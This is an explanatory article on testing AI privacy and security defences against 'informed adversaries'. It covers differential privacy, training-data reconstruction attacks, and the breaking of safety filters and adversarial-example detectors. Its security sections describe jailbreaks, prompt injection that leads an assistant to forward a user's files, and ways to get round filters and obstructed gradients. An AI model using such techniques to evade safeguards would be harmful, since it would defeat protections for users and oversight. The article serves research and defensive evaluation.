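# Testing AI privacy and security defences against attackers who know more than real ones

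## What an informed adversary is

An informed adversary is an attacker whom a test's designers give more knowledge than a real attacker is likely to have. In AI privacy research, the term refers more narrowly to someone who knows every record in a model's training data except one, and who uses the model to learn about that record. In AI security research, the nearest equivalent is an attacker who has the full design of the defence, for example the source code of the program that screens a chatbot's answers.

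Developers need to assume a particular attacker when they test a defence, because its strength, and therefore its score, depends on who is attacking. A filter that stops every attempt by a casual attacker may stop none by someone who has read its code. Similarly, a model that leaks nothing to a stranger may leak a lot to someone who already has most of the data. Researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about which attacker to assume.

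### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Access and budget would both count as capabilities in that taxonomy, but it is useful to separate them because an attacker can have plenty of one and little of the other.

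Attackers differ in their goals, knowledge, resources and access. For example, a chat model might be protected by a safety filter, a second program that reads each message and reply and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous. A prankster attacking this system is happy with any reply shocking enough to make a good screenshot, whereas a poisoner needs a recipe that works. A former employee might remember exactly which topics the filter covers but have only an ordinary account, which the developer can close. A criminal gang might have a thousand accounts and many graphics processors but no idea why its messages keep failing. A thief with a copy of the filter can spend hours running it privately to find messages that get through, but has no copy of the chat model, which stays on the developer's servers.

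White-box access means seeing a model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and its internal workings. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. The thief has white-box access to the filter and black-box access to the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add a level in between, where the attacker cannot see inside the model but gets its scores for each possible next word. They separately assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to learn whether a defence holds at all, not how much computation it takes to break. For many real attackers, the computing needed would decide whether an attack was practical. GCG, an automated method that searches for a short string of text that makes a model comply, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, by Nasr and colleagues' count. That is 256,000 queries to find a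 string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three days at one query a second.

Attacks on chat models fall into two categories. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that opens the email to summarise it might then forward the user's files to a stranger. Testers report the results of both as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. They also need to report how many attempts the attacker gets, because an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

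The easiest way to get such a number is a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested, often jailbreaks that worked on older models. An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the defence. Being adaptive is different from being informed. An attacker who has the filter's code but only tries last year's list of attacks is informed but not adaptive. Someone with only an account can still be adaptive, by watching which messages fail and rewriting them. The tests that researchers call strong usually combine the two, or try to, and language-model defences have done badly in them. Nasr and colleagues, for example, reached success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences they attacked.

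### Kerckhoffs and Shannon

The practice of assuming that the attacker knows the system comes from military cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By "the system" he meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key, which correspondents agree on and can change. He argued that a system held by many people is at risk in every engagement, even if none of them is disloyal. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern version, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

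Kerckhoffs's opponents argued that orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to break is good enough, and that an army can change its keys whenever it likes anyway. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve him. He also pointed out that once the enemy has broken one message, it can read every later one under the same key. He thought it essential that an army be able to change its keys, but foolish to count on it doing so in the middle of a long campaign. The present argument about patching is close to this one, with software updates in place of keys.

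Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the rule into a mathematical assumption that the enemy knows the system and the probability of each key, and lacks only the key in use. Shannon anticipated the objection that this is unrealistic and gave two answers. First, the assumption is weaker than it looks, because if the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher he is facing, the choice of type can be counted as part of the key. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will eventually find out the system.

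That sentence contains two claims. The claim that a pessimistic assumption is safe is close to a matter of logic, since any defence that withstands the better-informed attacker also withstands one who knows less and can do no more. The claim that the assumption is realistic in the long run is a prediction about enemies, which can be wrong in a given case. It also matters that a cipher has a key, a small random secret that designers can replace, which lets them reveal everything else. A person's medical record is neither random nor replaceable, and a safety filter has no obvious key.

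### One missing salary

In privacy, the counterpart of the key is the one record the attacker doesn't have. Suppose a firm with five employees publishes its exact average salary, 52,000 euros, and an attacker knows that four of them earn 41,000, 45,000, 48,000 and 56,000. All five salaries total 260,000 and the four she knows total 190,000, so the fifth employee earns 70,000. The same subtraction works at a firm of any size, as long as the attacker knows every salary but one. If she is missing two, she learns only their sum, and if she is missing all of them, she learns only the average.

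An adversary who knows every salary but one is realistic in the firm of five, where the other four could compare notes. In a firm of 10,000, hardly anyone outside the payroll office could know 9,999 salaries, and the payroll office already knows the last one. A firm might still test against this adversary because it can rarely list what outsiders know, and a release that keeps the last salary from her also keeps it from everyone who knows less. Partial knowledge is also sometimes enough to reveal a salary. If the firm publishes the average for 1,000 staff in March and for 999 in April, after one resignation and no other change, anyone can multiply each average by its headcount and subtract to find the leaver's salary, without knowing any other salary.

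The remedy is to add random noise to the published figure, and Dwork, McSherry and colleagues showed how much is enough in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). The amount depends on the figure's sensitivity, which is the most it can move when one person's record changes. If no salary exceeds 200,000, changing one salary out of 1,000 moves the average by at most 200. The firm then adds a random number, positive or negative, from the Laplace distribution, with an average size of 200/ε. The firm chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the published average is off by about 200, which hardly matters to readers. But the attacker has to multiply the average by 1,000 to work out the last salary, which multiplies the noise too, so her answer is off by 200,000 on average, the whole range of possible salaries. In the firm of five,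 the same protection requires noise of about 40,000 on an average of 52,000, which leaves the figure too inaccurate to be worth publishing.

### Differential privacy as a limit on betting odds

The guarantee behind this recipe now goes by the name of differential privacy (DP). Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes in a dataset and gives out a result, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair, taken in either order, and every set S of possible results,

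$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]+\delta .$$

Adding or removing one record, in other words, changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, plus a small allowance δ (delta). The definition in Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, has no δ. The allowance leaves room for rare outcomes at which the factor fails, and private training of neural networks normally uses it. (The salary calculation follows the 2006 convention, in which one record changes its value. A procedure that meets the add-or-remove version with ε, and no δ, meets the 2006 version with 2ε.)

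ε limits how much a result can raise betting odds. Ignoring δ, suppose someone would bet at even odds that Alice's record is in the dataset. By Bayes' rule, seeing the result multiplies those odds by the probability of that result with Alice in the data divided by its probability without her. Under the definition, this ratio cannot exceed e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 1.11:1, a probability of about 52%. With ε = 1, they reach at most 2.7:1, or 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000:1, so the inequality by itself rules out very little. No theorem determines the right value of ε, which Dwork and colleagues call a policy choice.

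An informed adversary knows an entire database except for one row. The 2006 paper by Dwork and colleagues takes the idea from earlier proofs and credits the term to *Practical Privacy* (Blum, Dwork and colleagues, 2005). The assumption served to separate facts about a population from facts about a person, and had little to do with pessimism about attackers. Suppose a study finds that smokers get heart disease more often. Anyone who knows that X smokes will then think X more likely to have heart disease, whether or not X took part in the study. Dwork and colleagues did not want to count that as a breach of privacy, because the database exists so that people can learn such things. An adversary who already has all the other rows could have worked out the correlation herself, so anything more she learns about X must come from X's own row.

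The 2006 definition covers an adversary with any amount of prior knowledge, as Dwork and colleagues remark, including one who knows nearly everything. In an appendix, they widened the term "informed adversary" to mean one who knows all but k of the entries (the salary attacker has k = 1). They proved that the version of their inequality for databases that differ in up to k entries is equivalent to a limit on how much such an adversary's beliefs can change. So differential privacy holds even if attackers know all the other records, but it does not assume that they do.

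### From averages to trained models

A trained model is also a very complicated statistic that someone computes from data and releases. An attacker can use it for membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, or for reconstruction, which means recovering the content of a training record. Which attack does more harm depends on the data. If a clinic trains a model on its patients' records, membership alone may reveal that a person had treatment. If a model is trained on photographs that people shared privately on a social network, everyone may know whose photographs were used, and the images themselves are the secret.

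Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) applied the salary attack to machine learning in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, with an attacker they describe as "powerful, albeit unrealistic". They also explain why an exact release cannot be private. If training involves no randomness, an attacker who knows the other records and has two candidates for the last one can train a model with each and see which matches the released model.

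DP-SGD is the standard way to add randomness to the training itself. Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a model in many small steps. At each step, every record in a small batch contributes a gradient, the direction in which the parameters would move to fit that record better. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise, which makes the result differentially private. Clipping limits how far one person can move the outcome, as the 200,000 ceiling did for salaries.

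A proof then gives an upper limit on ε for the whole training run. In a privacy audit, testers attack the private training method to measure a lower bound. Suppose a tester flips a fair coin to decide whether a record goes into the training data, and an attacker who sees the model guesses correctly 90% of the time. Her odds of being right are 9 to 1, so (ignoring δ and sampling error) ε must be at least ln 9, about 2.2. If she were right only 55% of the time, the bound would be about 0.2, and nobody could tell from that number alone whether the method was very private or the attacker was weak.

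### Three positions on testing

Some researchers hold that a test result should be trusted only if the attacker is informed and adapts to the defence. Others want testers to model attackers with the knowledge, access and money that real ones have. A third group emphasises reactive defence, in which operators deploy a system, watch for attacks and quickly patch each hole the attacks reveal.

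## The case for the informed adversary in privacy

Researchers give three main reasons for testing privacy against an informed adversary, though they seldom claim that such an attacker exists. They argue that nobody can foresee what an attacker will know, that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, and that a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker also holds against everyone who knows less. The last claim needs the most care, even though it sounds like plain logic.

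### Guessing what attackers know

Suppose a hospital publishes a table of admissions in which every combination of age group and district matches at least five patients, so that a neighbour cannot tell which row is whose. If all five women in their forties from one district have the same diagnosis, the neighbour still learns what each of them has. The hospital can require at least two diagnoses in each group, but if a group has only two, a neighbour who knows that a woman doesn't have one can infer that she has the other. *Flaws of syntactic privacy definitions* criticises several older definitions of anonymity for this kind of weakness. It compares many of them to patches on their predecessors, and warns that choosing one requires guessing what kind of attacker to expect, and that a wrong guess can be disastrous.

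If the hospital assumes that the attacker knows every record but one, it doesn't have to guess which of the other records she has or when she'll get them. The timing matters because a developer who publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The diagnosis of a patient in the training data may be just as sensitive in ten years, and someone with a copy of the model can wait for a breach at another company or for a better attack. So the developer has to consider everything attackers may learn for as long as the record matters, not only what they know on the day of release. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace it, though it can't take back the answers the model has already given.

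The claim about weaker attackers is Shannon's point that a pessimistic assumption is safe, because an attacker who knows more can always ignore part of what she knows.

### Four things the attacker gets

Balle and colleagues turned this argument into a threat model. Their attacker knows the released model's parameters, the training algorithm and its settings, and every training record except the target. The attacker may also have some side knowledge about the target. They justify each of these assumptions separately, some more convincingly than others.

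They concede that the known records give the attacker her biggest advantage, but they grant them for two reasons. First, a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against attackers who know less. Second, differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in a single record, so experimental results for an attacker who lacks only that record can be compared directly with the theory.

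White-box access is a much more plausible assumption. Many developers publish their models, and a determined attacker can reverse-engineer a model that ships inside a device or a program. In federated learning, where many participants train one model together by exchanging updates, a participant may routinely see the parameters. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, Balle and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm. They add that their main attack doesn't require the code, because the attacker only needs to be able to submit data to the training procedure and get models back.

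The attacker's side knowledge can be a public academic dataset or pages from relevant websites. An attacker who knows the other training records already has a fair idea of what the missing one looks like, because the developer thought they all belonged in the same training set.

### Recovering a point from a fitted line

A small regression shows how much these grants help the attacker. Suppose a firm has three workers and records each one's years of service, x, and weeks of sick leave, y. The records are (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1). The firm publishes the least-squares line for these records, y = 0.5 + 0.5x, and the attacker knows the first two records.

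If she has narrowed the third record down to (2,1) or (2,3), she can fit a line with each. With (2,1) she gets the published line, but with (2,3) she gets y = 0.17 + 1.5x, so she can rule out (2,3). This membership attack defeats any training without randomness, because the true candidate always reproduces the released model. It fails only if the false candidate reproduces the model too. For example, the two known points lie on the line y = 2x. Adding either (2,4) or (3,6), which are also on that line, doesn't change it, so an attacker choosing between those two could only guess.

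She doesn't need candidates, though. A residual is the observed y minus the y on the line. Least squares picks the intercept a and the slope b that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, so at the solution both derivatives of that sum are zero. The derivative with respect to a gives the first of these conditions, and the derivative with respect to b gives the second:

$$\sum_i r_i = 0,\qquad \sum_i r_i x_i = 0 .$$

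At (0,0) the line gives 0.5, so the residual is −0.5. At (1,2) it gives 1, so the residual is 1. These sum to 0.5, so the missing residual must be −0.5. The products of residual and x for the known points are 0 and 1, so the missing product must be −1, and the missing x is −1 divided by −0.5, which is 2. The line gives 1.5 there, and adding the residual of −0.5 gives y = 1. The attacker has recovered (2,1) exactly by solving two equations for two unknowns.

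Balle and colleagues prove a general version for linear, ridge and logistic regression with an intercept. Every extra feature adds one unknown and one equation, so the attacker can still solve for the whole record. Without a regularisation penalty, the missing record's value on feature j is

$$x_j=\frac{\sum_i r_i x_{ij}}{\sum_i r_i},$$

where the sums run over the known records. She then puts these values into the model to get its prediction, and corrects it by the missing residual to get y. (If the known residuals already sum to zero, the formula divides by zero. In the example this would mean that the missing point lies on the line through the other two, and she would learn only that.)

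Contrary to common intuitions about privacy, this attack needs no side knowledge about the target and does not depend on overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training data much better than new data. An attacker can recover the last record just as easily from a regression that generalises well, even though people often take overfitting as the sign that a model has memorised something.

The attack is fragile in other ways. If the attacker in the example lacks data on two workers, she has four unknowns but only two equations. She also needs precise parameters. If a firm with a million workers rounds its intercept to three decimal places, the rounding error is at most 0.0005, but it enters all million residuals, so the attacker's sum could be off by 500. The attack relies on digits that a statistician would normally leave out of a table, though rounding might not stop a cleverer attack.

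### Neural networks that invert neural networks

A neural network has no such equations to solve. Its training usually stops short of an exact optimum, and many different sets of parameters can fit the data about equally well. Balle and colleagues therefore had the attacker learn from examples how to recover a record from a model's parameters. She collects stand-in images that are not among the records she knows. For each one, she trains a "shadow model" on the known records plus that image, using the same training process as the developer. This gives her thousands of shadow models, each paired with the image added to its training data. She uses these pairs to train another network, the reconstructor, to produce an image from a model's parameters. Finally, she gives the reconstructor the released model's parameters.

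They tried this on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The digit classifiers had about 8,000 parameters and trained on 10,000 known images plus the target. The photograph classifiers had about 55,000 parameters and trained on 5,000 known images plus the target. For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 released models, each with a different target.

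A reconstructor could simply have learnt to draw plausible digits, so the researchers compared each reconstruction with the image most similar to the target among the attacker's known records and stand-ins. The comparison favours this baseline, because she couldn't have picked that image without seeing the target. If the reconstruction is closer still, she must have got information about the target from the model.

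By this standard, the attack worked on both datasets. The table gives the average squared error per pixel that Balle and colleagues found. An error lower than the one in the first row counts as a success.

| Condition | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Only the model's output scores, no parameters | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
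| Only some of the model's layers | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Released model uses ReLU units | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

Even without white-box access, an attacker who could only submit a few hundred images and read the model's raw scores beat the baseline on both datasets. Stand-in photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes, worked about as well as stand-ins from the target's own source, and with them the attack succeeded even when the target was one of some 50,000 training images. But to beat the baseline, the attacker needed many stand-ins and enough computing power to train about 8,000 shadow models on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

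ReLU units, a common component that outputs zero when its input is negative, protected the photographs but not the digits. With these units, more than 60% of the weights got no update from the target image, which may be why the parameters held less information about it.

### The starting parameters

The attack's success depended on the attacker knowing the random parameters from which training began. Without them, the error on MNIST was three times the baseline. Balle and colleagues gave the attacker five million shadow models, with 500 different starts for each of 10,000 stand-ins, but this didn't help.

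They suspect that no attack could succeed here, and their results on an easier task, inferring whether a given digit was in the training data, support this. They trained 1,000 models with the digit and 1,000 without it, and measured how well each model fitted it. When all the models started from the same initial weights, the two groups separated perfectly. When each model started from different initial weights, the groups overlapped almost completely, so even the digit's presence in the training data was hard to infer from this measure.

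The developer also feeds data to the model in a random order, usually in small batches, but the attacker could often succeed without knowing that order. When the learning rate (the size of each training step) was small, the MNIST attack worked even if she didn't know how the batches had been drawn. It became much harder when the learning rate was 20 times larger. Small steps seem to produce roughly the same model whatever the order, while large steps produce models that differ so much that her shadow models no longer resemble the released one.

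Relying on a random start as a defence is risky because an attacker may know the starting parameters. A developer may publish code that includes the random seed. A firm that fine-tunes a public model starts from parameters that anyone can download, and a participant in federated learning may also have seen the starting parameters. Another of the experiments suggests that the risk may be lower for fine-tuning. Reconstructions were worse when the released model was already more than 92% accurate before it was trained on the target, perhaps because a nearly finished model learns less from each new record.

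Critics object most to the attacker's other advantage, the known records, and the main experiments never remove it. In an appendix, Balle and colleagues come close to doing so. They trained a reconstructor on models built from one set of digits, then used it without retraining on models built from an entirely separate set, and it could still reconstruct digits. They wanted to save computation, but the result also suggests that an attacker may sometimes need only records that resemble the real ones. Digits are very similar to one another, so this may not hold for other data.

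### How a large ε can still stop reconstruction

Balle and colleagues also attacked models they had trained with differential privacy. The attack failed even at values of ε far too large to rule out membership inference, and at those values the models lost almost no accuracy. With stronger privacy, the reconstructor produced convincing digits unrelated to the target.

This could mean only that their attack was weak. They give a better explanation, which they call reconstruction robustness. Let κ (kappa) be the attacker's chance of getting close enough to the target with her best guess before she sees the model. If training satisfies differential privacy with ε and no δ, her chance after seeing the model is at most

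$$\gamma \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If the developer had left the target out, the attacker could learn nothing about it from the model beyond what she could work out from the other records, so she would guess correctly with probability at most κ. Including the target raises the probability of any outcome, including a correct guess, by a factor of at most e^ε, so her probability of success is at most e^ε κ.

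At ε = 8, where the factor is about 3,000, the formula rules out nothing in membership inference, because κ is already one half. A random 12-digit account number is another matter. Her blind guess succeeds once in a trillion, and the model can raise that to about three in a billion. A random four-digit PIN lies in between, because one chance in 10,000 could become as much as 30%. (A δ adds its own allowance to each of these, 1 in 100,000 in the experiments.)

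An image has far more possible values than an account number. An MNIST digit, for example, has 784 pixels. If the attacker knew only that the image, as a list of 784 numbers, lay within distance 1 of the origin, and she had to guess it to within a distance of one half, κ would be about 10^−236. Even with ε = 500, her chance of success would be less than one in a billion billion.

But no attacker is that ignorant. She knows that the target is a digit and has thousands of others to learn from, so her true κ is much larger, and nobody knows how large. Anyone who chose the informed adversary because side information is impossible to foresee therefore still has a problem, since the assumption covers only what she knows about the other records. A developer who relies on a large ε must still guess what she knows about the target. Balle and colleagues describe this as agreeing on one number, κ, and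 think that developers needn't be very cautious about it because the bound already assumes that she has the rest of the data. They leave to future work the question of how much a cautious assumption about the other records can make up for an optimistic one about the target.

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a guess about what the attacker knows has to assume that the attacker might have narrowed the target down to any two candidates. Balle and colleagues show that any method that makes exact reconstruction unlikely enough for every such pair must be differentially private, and stopping that attacker requires a small ε.

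### Reconstruction research since 2022

The largest models in these experiments had about 100,000 parameters, and the photograph classifiers were right only 40 to 50% of the time. Balle and colleagues didn't claim that criminals could use their attack. Researchers have since studied what an attacker can reconstruct if she starts with none of the training records.

Some published models reveal quite a lot about their training data. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, studied decision trees and rule lists, which developers often publish in full so that people can check how they reach decisions. A decision tree sorts records by a series of questions, and software commonly prints how many training records of each class ended up in each branch. If two records with label 0 went down the branch where the first attribute is at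 least 12, a reader learns that two people in the data have that label and a value in that range. In a toy example with four records and three attributes, reading the tree removed about a quarter of the uncertainty about the dataset. Ferry and colleagues extended the method to rule lists, where a record that reaches the second rule must have failed the first. They also found that, at the same accuracy, trees and lists optimised as a whole tended to leak less than ones built greedily, one question at a time, because they were often more compact. The attacker learns a range of possible values for each record, which is much less than an informed adversary would learn, but she only has to read what the developer published.

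In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, Levi and Dagan (2026) asked when an attacker who can do membership inference can also do reconstruction. The obvious method, running the membership test on every possible record and keeping those that pass, usually fails because there are so many possible records that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false matches than true ones.

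Their theorem gives conditions under which the attack works. The attacker lists n²/δ candidates, where n is the number of training records and δ is here a small probability of failure. The training data must be a random sample from that list. She tests every candidate, and if her test has a false-positive rate of the order of δ²/n², then with probability close to 1 she returns only training records, and finds about the same share of them as the test normally detects. With 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, she would need a list of 100 million candidates and a test that wrongly flags about one in ten billion. If that test detected a tenth of the training records, she would recover about 100 of them without having known any beforehand.

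This attacker's advantage is that she designs the distribution from which the data come, to suit the learning algorithm she is attacking, and knows its parameters. She is another kind of informed adversary, who knows everything about the population but nothing about the sample drawn from it. Levi and Dagan use her to prove a limit on a standard class of learning problems, stochastic convex optimisation, in which the loss is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. In one such problem, with far more dimensions than records, they consider any algorithm that is accurate on every distribution and uses about as few records as accuracy allows. They show that there is always some distribution on which the attacker can recover a constant fraction of the algorithm's training records. Developers can't use the theorem to estimate the risk to their own data, because the attacker built the distribution in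 the proof. But it does show that no algorithm for this problem can be both accurate and safe from reconstruction on every distribution while using so few records and avoiding the trade-offs of differential privacy.

### Ten relatives with one disease

Differential privacy was meant to limit what an attacker learns from the release. An attacker who starts out knowing more always ends up knowing at least as much as one who knows less, but she doesn't necessarily learn more from the release.

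Suppose a clinic publishes the number of people on a street who have a certain infection, adding Laplace noise with an average size of 2, enough to protect one person at ε = 0.5. A family of ten lives on the street, and the infection spreads so easily that either all ten have it or none do. An informed adversary targeting Alice, one of the ten, already knows everyone else's status. The adversary can therefore infer Alice's status from that of her nine relatives, and learns nothing from the release.

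A second attacker can learn far more than the informed adversary despite knowing less to begin with. He knows only about the neighbours, seven of whom are infected, so for him the true count is either 7 or 17. If the published figure is 17 or more, it is e^5 (about 148) times as likely with the family infected as without. If he thought the two equally likely before, he is now more than 99% sure that the family is infected. When the family is infected, the published figure is 17 or more half the time. The guarantee for a single record allows a factor of e^0.5 (about 1.65), which would have taken him from 50% to 62%.

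Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No free lunch in data privacy*, made the general objection that no method, including differential privacy, can deliver both privacy and useful results without some assumption about how the data were generated. To show what happens without such an assumption, they defined "free-lunch privacy", which requires any two datasets, however different, to give nearly the same results. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) confirms that this definition limits the leakage about every record however the records are correlated, whereas differential privacy does so if the records are independent. But a clinic that followed it would have to publish nearly the same figures for a street with no infections and a street where everyone is ill.

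The second attacker still knew a lot, since he needed the status of every neighbour to know that the count was either 7 or 17. If the clinic had published one figure for a whole city, he couldn't have detected a difference of ten cases among all the people he knew nothing about. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* makes the related point that a release can leak noticeably less than its ε suggests if the attacker is very uncertain about the dataset. So the objection is most serious for narrow statistics about groups whose members resemble one another.

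### What Ada's record causes

Researchers who replied to Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept the mathematics. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, list the mathematical facts that everyone agrees on. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a record if the records are independent or if she already knows all the others, but not otherwise. Some researchers concluded that the definition implicitly assumes independent records, and others that it assumes a "strong adversary". Tschantz and colleagues think both groups mistook a statement about causes for a statement about correlations.

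Their example is a survey about a genetic disease that Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so his answer carries information about her. If someone could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, the survey's result would change by two routes, through her answer and through his, and the effect could be twice as large as ε allows for one record. But if someone changes only the answer that Ada hands in, Byron's stays the same. Changing one person's entry by hand is what the definition of differential privacy describes. In the notation of causal inference, where do(D = d) means setting D to d from outside, it says that

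$$\Pr[O=o\mid do(D_i=d)]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[O=o\mid do(D_i=d')]$$

for every person i, every pair of answers d and d′, every result o and every population, whether or not its members are related. Tschantz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the usual definition (with no δ, and with a blank answer standing for someone who stays out). It needs no assumption about the data or the attacker.

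Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes between secrets about you and secrets from you. Ada's disease status is a secret about her, and a study can reveal it even if she doesn't take part, as research linking smoking to heart disease can for a smoker. Her survey answer is a secret from her, and she can decide whether to hand it over. Under the causal guarantee, handing it over will make little difference to anything the survey publishes.

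Kasiviswanathan and Smith, whose work Tschantz and colleagues discuss, give a version in terms of beliefs. However much or little an attacker knows, differential privacy keeps what she believes after seeing the real result close to what she would have believed if Ada's record had been different, though the ε in their proof is somewhat larger. The claim that a defence against informed attackers works against all attackers therefore seems correct only for the difference that one record makes. A less informed attacker can still learn about a person from the records of her relatives.

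This guarantee is enough for Ada if she is deciding whether to take part, because Byron's answer would reveal the same thing even if she stayed out. It is less adequate for the clinic, which is responsible for all ten members of the family on the street and could have protected them together. A limit of ε per record becomes at most 10ε for ten records, so the clinic could aim for 0.05 per person and get 0.5 for the family, but the noise would be ten times as large. The clinic would also have to know which people to group together, and grouping them by household would not be enough because contagion spreads between households.

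Other researchers have tried to write the correlations into the definition of privacy. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) names four such frameworks: Pufferfish, membership privacy, Bayesian differential privacy and coupled-worlds privacy. In Pufferfish, the designer lists the secrets to protect and the beliefs that attackers might hold about how the data arose. That deals with the family of ten, but the designer must again guess what attackers know, which the informed adversary was supposed to make unnecessary. The dispute over the US census involves similar disagreements about what counts as a disclosure.

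Correlated records are a practical problem for anyone who trains a language model. Levi and Dagan mention the concern that private information in natural language may not correspond to single training records. If someone's phone number appears in the signatures of 40 emails and the developer treats each email as one record, a guarantee with ε = 0.5 per email allows ε = 20 for the number, and e^20 is about 485 million. That guarantee still gives some protection to a random 12-digit account number, but none to a phone number if the attacker already knows all but the last four digits. The developer can count all of one person's emails as a single record, but this reduces accuracy, and the number may still appear in emails that other people wrote.

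## The case for the informed adversary in security

A developer who trains with DP-SGD has a proven limit on what any attacker can learn from one record, including attackers who use methods nobody has invented yet. Developers of safety filters rarely have a comparable guarantee. They have to test the filter by attacking it themselves, and a good score may mean either that the filter is strong or that the attack was weak.

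Many security researchers therefore want the attacker in a test to know the whole defence and to design the attack after the developer has settled on it. Real attacks happen in that order, because a developer has to choose a filter before releasing it, and attackers can then study it for as long as it stays in use. They may know little at first and learn from the system's responses. A tester with two weeks can't repeat years of that study, but knowing the design makes up for some of the missing time.

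If a defence stops the best-informed attacker, it should stop everyone else too, and the argument for this is simpler in security than in privacy. In the clinic example, what an attacker learned was measured by how much their beliefs changed, so a less informed attacker could learn more than an informed one. A jailbreak is judged by what the model outputs, and someone who has read the filter's code can send any message that someone who hasn't read it can send. But the argument applies to a defence that stops everything an informed attacker could do, and a test covers only what one team of testers tried.

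### One success is enough

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a defence is robust, while the defence's developer has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack therefore shows only that the defence withstood that attack.

In image classification, an adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. To make one, the attacker writes a loss function, which measures how far the image is from fooling the classifier. She calculates its gradient to find which small change to the pixels would lower the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats the process.

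Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten methods for detecting altered images. One method ran each image about 30 times through a network with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first merged the classifier and the detector into one function and attacked that, an approach that had beaten other detectors. It failed here, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images.

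If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, the detector would have looked fairly robust. Instead, they worked out that the merged function was badly scaled for gradient descent, and wrote a new loss to make many copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, give the same wrong answer. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector still made attacks harder, because the changes to colour photographs had to be about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

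They tested the ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know that a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew everything, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. A third attacker knew the type of detector but not its parameters, so she trained a substitute on separate data and attacked that. On handwritten digits, images made this way fooled the real dropout detector 90% of the time, so keeping its parameters secret would have given little protection.

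### Rounding the pixels

Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest ten before the classifier receives the image. Changing a pixel from 142 to 143 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which changes to try. But changing it from 142 to 146 still alters the classifier's input, and the classifier is as easy to fool as before. The attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then restore the rounding to check whether the altered image works.

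Athalye and colleagues found that many published defences had this kind of flaw. Some broke the gradient with operations like rounding, some randomised it, and others ran such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The researchers attacked the randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and those with long chains by rewriting the problem in variables that avoided the chain.

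They applied these methods to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obstructed gradients. Within the limits that the original papers had set for attackers, the new attacks partly broke one of the seven and completely broke the other six, whose accuracies fell to 9% or less.

One defence that passed was adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. This result supports the case for strong tests, because a test that every defence failed would not help anyone choose between them.

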